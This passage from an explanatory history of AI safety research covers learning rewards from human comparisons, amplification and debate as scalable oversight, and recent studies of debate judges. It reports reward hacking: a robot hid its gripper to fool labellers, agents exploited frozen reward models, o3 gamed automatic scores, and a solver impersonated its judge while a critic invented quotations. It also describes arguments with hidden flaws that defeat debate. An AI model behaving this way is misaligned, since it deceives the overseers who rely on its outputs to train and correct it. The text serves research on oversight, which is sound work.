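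The other four environments use balancing a pole on a cart as the task, and they fit the five problems less well. The prediction tasks have some connection with oversight, because an agent that announces its next five actions would be easier to supervise. Off switches aren't among the five problems, but they were a topic of theoretical work that year, and Krakovna's review mentions two papers on agents that accept being shut down.

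At the start of 2017, OpenAI had at least a toy environment or a video for each of the five problems except side effects, counting the pendulum tasks.

OpenAI removed the safety group from *gym* on 25 January 2018, together with the board games and two other groups, because nobody at OpenAI was maintaining them, according to the change log. It encouraged their authors and users to set up their own repositories. OpenAI called this a long-needed cleanup, and since the board games were removed at the same time, it doesn't seem to have been a judgement on safety research. But the removal does suggest that OpenAI's safety team, which by then had been working on scalable oversight for more than a year, had no use for the pendulum tasks.

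## Learning rewards from human comparisons

In June 2017 OpenAI's safety team and researchers at DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues), which describes a way to train an agent without anyone writing a reward function. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, which researchers now call a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the network's predictions instead of a score.

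Others had already trained agents on human ratings and comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. Extending this to harder tasks was difficult because an agent controlled by a deep neural network may need thousands of hours of experience, more than people can watch and grade. A reward model trained on human judgments of a small sample can score the rest.

The method also avoids the mistake in the boat race, where the researchers relied on the game's built-in score. People watching clips of CoastRunners could have preferred the ones in which the boat moved along the course.

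### How the training works

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system cuts clips of one or two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, leaving out the pairs that the person couldn't compare.

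The agent starts by acting at random, so people at first choose between bad clips and slightly better ones. As the agent improves, its clips show behaviour that the reward model was not trained on, and people's new choices correct the model's predictions about that behaviour. In the Atari experiments, people made 500 comparisons before training began, then made them less and less often as training went on.

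Christiano and colleagues also tried to ask people only for useful comparisons. They trained several reward models at once, usually three, each on a different random sample of people's choices. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used each model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs for which the predictions differed most.

### The preference formula

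The reward model gives every step of a clip a number, $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. The summed rewards of two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, determine the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

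This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Chess rating systems use the same idea to turn wins and losses into a number for each player.

Write $p$ for this probability. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the following loss as small as possible over the set $D$ of recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{D} \big( \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1 - p) \big)$$

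Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the person's answer. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$. If they chose the second, the values swap, and if they called it a tie, both are ½.

Take two invented clips of three steps each. The model gives the steps of the first clip rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which add up to 2. It gives the steps of the second 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

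$$\hat P = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} \approx 0.73.$$

If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If they choose the second, it is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training lowers the rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. A single choice doesn't show which of the three steps made the person prefer that clip. The model can learn this only from many clips that share some features and differ in others.

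Adding the same amount to every step's reward would not change the predictions, because the clips are equally long. The learned rewards therefore have no natural zero, so Christiano and colleagues normalized them to an average of zero before training the agent.

They also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, the probability approaches 1 as the gap between two clips grows, so one careless click on an obvious pair would produce an enormous loss. The assumption changes the 0.73 above to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05 \approx 0.71$ and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. The loss from a single wrong click is therefore at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.

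### Results on robots and Atari games

The benchmark tasks all had a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They also removed less obvious hints about the reward. For example, episodes normally end when a robot falls over, and the agent can infer from this that falling is bad, so they replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games.

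Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds each. For reference, the researchers also used a simulated labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, such as hopping and swimming, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues thought the learned reward might be easier to learn from, because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. However, the human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two tasks.

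The seven Atari games were harder. On *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or nearly match ordinary training. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, the agents improved a lot but never matched it. The researchers also collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, which often trained agents about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. In *Enduro*, a driving game, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random hardly ever passes another car, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing one, which gave the agent something to learn from.

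These tests show that a reward model can recover a goal that somebody has already worked out. The contractors didn't have to decide what good hopping was, because their instructions were to judge the robot first by its centre's movement to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker, which is close to a reward function in words. The researchers also dropped the penalty for large joint forces from the robots' usual reward, because a reward learned from video clips can only cover what the clips show, and those forces aren't visible.

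### The backflip

A better test is a task that has no reward function. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

Someone at OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same backflip. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a sum that included the robot's height, weighted 0.3, and two other quantities, weighted 0.1 and 0.05. It worked, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. It isn't obvious how to choose such weights, but anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

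Agents also learned two other new behaviours. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In *Enduro*, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for much of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted the behaviour. Members of the research team made all of these comparisons. The evidence of success is mostly video, since there was no true reward to measure it.

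### Where the method failed

OpenAI and DeepMind announced the paper a day apart and described its weak results differently. DeepMind's post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), names *Q\*bert* and *Breakout* as games where the method "failed to work at all". OpenAI's post doesn't name a game where the method failed. It reports strong and sometimes superhuman results in many environments, and gives a *Breakout* agent as an example of one that had learned to anticipate rewards.

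The paper's results support DeepMind's account of *Q\*bert*, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The agent trained with human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. "Failed to work at all" seems too harsh for *Breakout*, at least for the runs with simulated comparisons. Agents in those runs scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons, still well below the scores from ordinary training.

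### The 2016 proposal and the 2017 experiment

Amodei saw the paper as work on scalable oversight as well as reward hacking. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed two similar experiments, in which an agent would learn Atari games from a few rewards it requested and robot locomotion from rewards supplied by a person.

Amodei and colleagues had imagined an easier task, in which the agent could see the score on the screen and would mainly have to learn that this number was what mattered, though they also considered a version without the displayed score. More ambitiously, they hoped that "a handful" of requests would be enough. The 2017 agents never saw the score and needed thousands of comparisons per game.

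Another difference is that the 2016 agent would have received actual rewards, while the 2017 agent learned only which of two clips was better. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training some reward models on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. People also found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

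"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave particular attention to agents that choose their own questions, but choosing questions was the least successful part of the 2017 system. The system showed people the clips on which its reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this worked worse than showing them clips at random.

The savings in human time were large all the same. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make

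$$5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25 = 275{,}000 \text{ steps},$$

or about 0.55% of the total. (DeepMind's post puts the share that people had to review at around 0.1%.) Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing for one run about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon stop being worthwhile.

But the method reduces only the number of judgements people have to make. Each judgement must still be quick and reliable, and a user might need hours to evaluate how well the cleaning robot in the 2016 paper met its objective. Nobody can judge a business plan or a long proof from a two-second clip. The 2017 paper is therefore a good solution to the semi-supervised version of scalable oversight, in which rewards are correct but rare, but it doesn't address the harder version.

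It clearly counts as safety work by the other two tests. The paper presents the method as a response to the worry about wrong objectives, and OpenAI called its post "representative of the work done by OpenAI's safety team". Amodei told Wiblin that some colleagues saw the work as ordinary machine learning research and couldn't tell what it had to do with far more capable AI. Amodei himself said that "by no means does this solve all safety problems."

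### Hacking a learned reward

The method produced reward hacking of its own, in two quite different ways.

One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging the clips were fooled and preferred this behavior. The reward model may have predicted their choices perfectly, but those choices were wrong, and more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced the behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

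The other case was in *Pong*, in an experiment where the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots forever. Human error can't explain this, because the comparisons came from the simulated labeller, which makes no mistakes. The early clips showed an agent that played badly. Once it played better, it reached situations that none of those clips covered, and the reward model had to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explained that such a model can overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, which then attracts the agent to them. The agent's own learning therefore causes distributional shift for the reward model.

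"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had suggested "reward pretraining" as a defence against reward hacking. This means training a reward function in advance and then fixing it so that the agent can't influence it. The paper also warned that the reward function could then no longer learn, which might create other weaknesses. The endless rallies are an example. Continuing to ask people for comparisons prevents them, but it also gives the agent more chances to be rewarded for fooling people, as the gripper was. Fixes like the white lines on the screen prevent such fooling only when somebody has noticed the mistake.

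OpenAI released its code as a package called RL-Teacher. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, the package included the reward model, an example agent and a web page for comparing clips, and had less than 1,000 lines of code excluding the agents.

### Adding demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addresses two further weaknesses of comparisons. Four of its six authors were at DeepMind, and Irving and Amodei were at OpenAI. The first weakness is that a comparison carries very little information, so a person can give the agent only a few hundred bits per hour. The second is that the method depends on the agent doing something worth comparing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring an underground temple, an agent that acts at random almost never scores, so nearly all of its clips are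 equally worthless and the person can't use them to show it what to do.

Their solution was to start with recordings of an expert playing. The agent first learned to imitate the expert and then improved through comparisons, as in the 2017 method. In some runs the system also made comparisons automatically by pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. The experiments covered nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons in each, mostly from a simulated labeller.

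The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The next table compares the average scores of the agent trained with demonstrations and automatic comparisons, the expert, and a similar agent trained on the game's real score.

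| Game | Human expert | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

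Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman play only in *Pong* and *Enduro*. The expert was not very good at either, losing at *Pong* by eight points on average.

*Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, had the worst result relative to the real score. The agent never learned to surface for air, because the extra time spent shooting outweighed the small penalty for the game ending. Comparisons also convey the order of rewards much better than their size. A person who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10, so the model had trouble learning that rescuing a full load of divers was worth far more than shooting enemies.

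The 2018 system chose clips at random because Ibarz and colleagues had found that choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed gave no improvement and slowed training.

### When people teach the wrong thing

Human labellers did better than the simulated one only in *Beamrider* and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. They clicked the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, but in most games errors at that rate made little difference, and the larger problem was that they tried to help the agent.

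In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the labellers cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about points. The agent could gain by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The 2017 instructions for *Breakout* had listed hitting the ball with the paddle before breaking blocks, which may have contributed. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the labellers punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements because they looked promising.

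The labellers repeated these mistakes, which programmers had been making in reward functions since the bicycle that rode in circles. The labellers added bonuses for apparent progress, and the agents collected them.

### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then ran the most direct test of reward hacking in either paper. They took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original training, because the new agent had a finished reward model from the first step.

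The new agents didn't do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. During training, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. The new agents had found loopholes in reward models that had worked well for the agents trained alongside them.

Part of the explanation is timing. The learned rewards generally matched the real ones well over 1,000 steps but were less precise over 25. If a model gives some of the reward for a key just before the agent picks it up, an agent that always goes on to take the key will earn about the right total. Another agent could approach the key, back away and approach again, collecting that early reward each time. During the original training, people would have seen such behaviour in the clips and marked it down, but a frozen model no longer receives these corrections.

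Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that continued human feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. That holds for the simulated labeller, which always has access to the real score, but it is harder to accept for the human runs. The agent that dropped the ball to get an easy hit scored well in a way that defeated the purpose of the game, even though people were comparing its clips throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues classed this as a mismatch between the labeller's goal and the game's, but it also looks like reward hacking by the 2016 definition.

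The test also depended on having a real score to compare with the predicted reward. A task like the backflip has no such score, so a rising predicted reward would look like success. Still, the test was close to the kind of experiment "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had called for, one that deliberately causes reward hacking and tests a remedy.

### From Atari to language models

The 2017 method became far more important for language models than for games or robots. OpenAI first applied it to text in 2019, and the general approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model using RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the paper by Christiano and colleagues "the primary reference" for the early period of RLHF's history.

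Developers still use much of this design to train language models, though people now compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips. The reward model is still commonly fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula. Some developers have dropped the separate reward model and use methods such as direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, which trains the language model directly on people's comparisons.

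The old failures also persist. In over-optimisation, training keeps raising the predicted reward after answers stop improving. Lambert calls this inevitable with reward models of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, lists open problems including noisy, subjective judgements and the need for reward models to generalise from limited and possibly biased data.

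Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training". Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. Most of the innovation has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by running code the model has written. For such tasks, developers have gone back to automatic scores. These are cheap and don't depend on a person's impression, but OpenAI's o3 exploited scores of this kind in METR's tests.

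## Amplification and debate for tasks people cannot judge

Learning from comparisons works only if people can tell which of two results is better. Most people can do this for clips of a backflip, but few could reliably pick the better of two designs for a city's transit system. In 2018 OpenAI's safety team proposed two ways to train AI systems for such tasks. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the model. In debate, two models argue about the answer in front of a human judge.

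*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy, and managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can take in enough information to judge such work directly, and its results may take years to appear.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed scalable oversight for tasks that people could judge correctly, but too slowly to do it often. The 2018 papers on amplification and debate dealt with tasks that people might misjudge even with plenty of time.

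### Iterated amplification

Someone who can't answer a question may still be able to split it into easier questions and combine the answers. Christiano and his colleagues built a training method on this assumption. They write $H$ for the human expert, $X$ for the model, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the expert working with several copies of the model. Training repeats three steps:

1. $H$ receives a question and asks a series of subquestions. A separate copy of $X$ answers each one, and $H$ uses the answers to write a final answer.
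2. $X$ learns to predict that final answer directly from the original question.
3. The improved $X$ gives better answers to subquestions, so $H$ and the copies can now answer harder questions.

A second network learns to imitate how the expert $H$ splits questions and combines answers. It soon produces the training data in place of $H$, which saves the expert's time.

One of the test tasks shows how this works. A permutation is a fixed rearrangement, such as a particular way of shuffling 64 cards. Write $\sigma(x)$ for the place where one shuffle puts the card from position $x$, and $\sigma^k(x)$ for its place after $k$ shuffles. Suppose the question is where the card in position 3 ends up after 13 shuffles. With invented numbers, the exchange goes like this:

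- $H$ asks where the card in position 3 will be after 6 shuffles, and a copy of $X$ answers 8.
- $H$ asks where a card in position 8 will be after 6 shuffles, and another copy answers 5.
- $H$ looks up where a single shuffle moves the card in position 5, and finds 2.

The final answer is therefore 2, because

$$\sigma^{13}(3) = \sigma(\sigma^6(\sigma^6(3))) = \sigma(\sigma^6(8)) = \sigma(5) = 2.$$

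$X$ then trains to answer 2 when it sees the original question, without going through the steps.

This works only if $X$ can already handle 6 shuffles, and at the start it answers at random. But $H$ can work out two or three shuffles without $X$'s help by looking up single ones, so $X$ learns those first. It then learns to answer questions about 4 to 7 shuffles, followed by 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63, without anyone giving it the correct answers at any stage.

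The other four tasks were finding the shortest path through a network, tracing a point in a set of trees back to its root, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, and adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern. Christiano and colleagues found that amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers, although it took about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to $H$, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it.

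In these experiments, $H$ was a short program, not a person, and it always split the questions correctly. The results show that a model can learn from a target that its own copies help produce, even though the target keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

Errors can also build up. Suppose $X$ answers questions about two or three shuffles correctly 99% of the time, and each later stage needs two correct answers from the stage before. If training neither corrects nor adds errors, accuracy falls to 98%, 96%, 92% and then 85% for 32 to 63 shuffles. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one stage to the next, but real questions may need more stages and have messier answers.

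### Debate

The same team had published the other method, debate, five months earlier. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote in *AI safety via debate* that they came up with it while trying to understand amplification better. Two agents receive a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debates are necessary only during training, and afterwards the model can answer without one.

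"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

The two debaters never discuss beaches, prices or jet lag. If both are strong debaters, Alice raised the passport because it was her best chance of winning, so her loss is evidence that her other arguments would have failed too. In this way, a short debate can settle a question that has a huge number of possible arguments.

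All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they considered an empirical question.

### The complexity-theory argument

They supported the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one agent proposes answers and the judge only checks them, as people did with the backflip, the pair can solve the problems in NP, which probably contains many more.

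Now let Alice make a statement $x$ and Bob a reply $y$ before the judge, $H$, gives a verdict on question $q$. Alice can be sure of winning only if

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, if some statement of hers survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

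Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picked until a single number is left.

| Ranges | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 and 8–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
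| 8–11 and 12–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–13 and 14–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14 and 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 isn't prime. Doubling the range adds one round, so 64 rounds would be enough for a range of 18 quintillion numbers.

The result assumes that both sides play perfectly. Bob has to know the true count for every range, which for very large numbers could take an impossible amount of computation. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on a simple step and that the problem can be broken into such steps. Irving and colleagues therefore described it as only an analogy. They worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and that training might go in cycles in which both agents become honest, forget how to catch lies, and then find that lying works again.

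### Debates about handwritten digits

Their one experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw the whole image. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misstate a pixel's value, but the second could choose pixels that misled the judge.

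| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate where the liar can change its claim | Debate where the liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the test of commitment, the liar tried all nine false digits in separate games on each image, and the honest side had to win all nine. Even by this strict standard, commitment made lying much harder, because the liar could no longer switch to whichever digit best fitted the revealed pixels. Successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

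The debaters chose each pixel with a search program rather than a learned strategy. The program simulated 10,000 continuations before each choice and had full access to the judge, so the experiment came close to the perfect play that the theory assumes. Comparing debate with random pixels was also a weak test. Later studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

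Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to a human judge. The honest player usually won, but these were informal games.

### The plan to test human judges

Neither experiment could show whether people are good enough judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed testing this with people in all three roles, since the language models of the time couldn't debate. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability to correct their biases, while judges below it would reward debaters for exploiting those biases. Nobody knew on which side most people fell. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", much as earlier research had found amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals.

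A good test question has an answer that the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge still needs some facts to check. The debaters' manner should not reveal which one is lying. The cat-and-dog game fails this last condition because the judge can ask both players to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar would struggle to do this, but an AI system might not.

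Irving and Askell had already tried a few debates about theoretical computer science with a layperson as judge. In the first, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding or correct it. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions. In their announcement of the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists full time.

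### Beyond the 2016 problem

The safety team produced this work. Both 2018 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the amplification paper does so when discussing the danger of optimising a stand-in for the real goal. Researchers now generally class amplification and debate as scalable oversight.

Amplification and debate don't fit the 2016 definition closely, though. Besides semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Amodei and colleagues had suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent gives tasks to sub-agents and rewards them for completing them. Amplification also delegates, but the top-level agent in the 2016 proposal still receives the true reward from time to time. Amplification has no outside reward, and the goal exists only in the way a person splits questions and combines answers.

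The experiments also did not test the harder problem of tasks beyond human scale, for which nobody would have the right answers. The researchers had the right answers for the digits and the card shuffles, and needed them to measure success.

### Tasks that may not split

Amplification fails if a hard task can't be divided into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues replied that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, it can still learn from their answers. The model learns the final answers, not the procedure that produced them, so it can also find its own shortcuts. Organisations of people also often achieve more than any individual could.

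For the transit system, they suggested comparing the usefulness, costs and risks of each design. Usefulness can then be divided into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers, and cost into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. This is a plausible start, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is weighing a cheap design against a reliable one and noticing if the list has missed something important. A team of engineers would discuss such problems with one another, but each copy of $X$ sees only its own subquestion.

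There has been little progress on this. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having people split up tasks is hard to scale to complex ones, and proposes training a stronger AI system to do the splitting. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the question of which tasks can usefully be split "remains open".

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

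The most damaging result for debate came from OpenAI's own follow-up, *Debate update*, in which Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to fix various problems, but a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They write in their summary, reproduced in BlueDot Narrated's audio edition, *Debate Update*, that this may be "an important quantitative limitation" for amplification as well as debate.

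Suppose Alice presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, and Bob knows that the conclusion is false. At least one step must be wrong, but finding it would take far more computation than either of them has. Bob has to challenge one step, and he will almost certainly pick a correct one. The PSPACE result avoids this problem only because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. In its version of debate, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce.

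*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that keeps debates short. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice must then name a part for which Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she can't, Bob wins.

Say that Alice claims a program works because each of its 100 parts works. Bob suspects a bug but can't find it, so he gives each part a 99% chance of working. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them work is

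$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If Alice doesn't know where the bug is either, she can't reliably point to a bad estimate, and hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

This also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If all 100 parts work, she can object only that each 99% should be 100%, and that difference may be too small to win on. She does better with overlapping evidence, such as many tests that together make the program's correctness likely even if Bob doubts any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An honest Bob can win on average against false claims, stable or not. The method therefore rejects some true claims but should rarely accept false ones. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers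 have since corrected it.

### Recent tests of judges

Debate has attracted more interest in recent years than amplification. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes debate as more promising than relying on models to generalise well from weak supervision, mainly because of debate's theoretical properties. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. One step, which depends on the judges, is that an agent that does well in debates must be mostly honest.

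Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a study close to the 2019 plan, but with AI debaters. They asked 507 people about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. Around half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The groups finished only nine points apart because the debate group had started lower. Accuracy of 57.6% on a question with two answers is a weak signal for training. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

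Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right. The opponent's speeches were the same with and without the trick, so the opponent never had a chance to expose it. A live opponent might reduce the effect, but debaters trained to win might find better tricks.

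With AI judges, the results depend on the models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the PSPACE argument, which attributes the power of debate to having many rounds.

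None of these studies trained the debaters against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90% of cases. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and it didn't collapse afterwards.

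This is the best evidence so far that debate can reduce reward hacking, but the critic learned to hack the judge too. When critiques could be any length, the critic won almost every time by writing long ones, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. When the judge was even weaker, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, so extra rounds of debate may matter more during training than Elasky and colleagues found in their tests of finished models.

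## Human preferences applied to language models in 2019

Amplification and debate both depend on models that can discuss a question in words, but OpenAI had tested these methods on card shuffles and pixels. In September 2019, its safety team applied the comparison method from the robot and Atari experiments to ordinary English. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to write text that people preferred.

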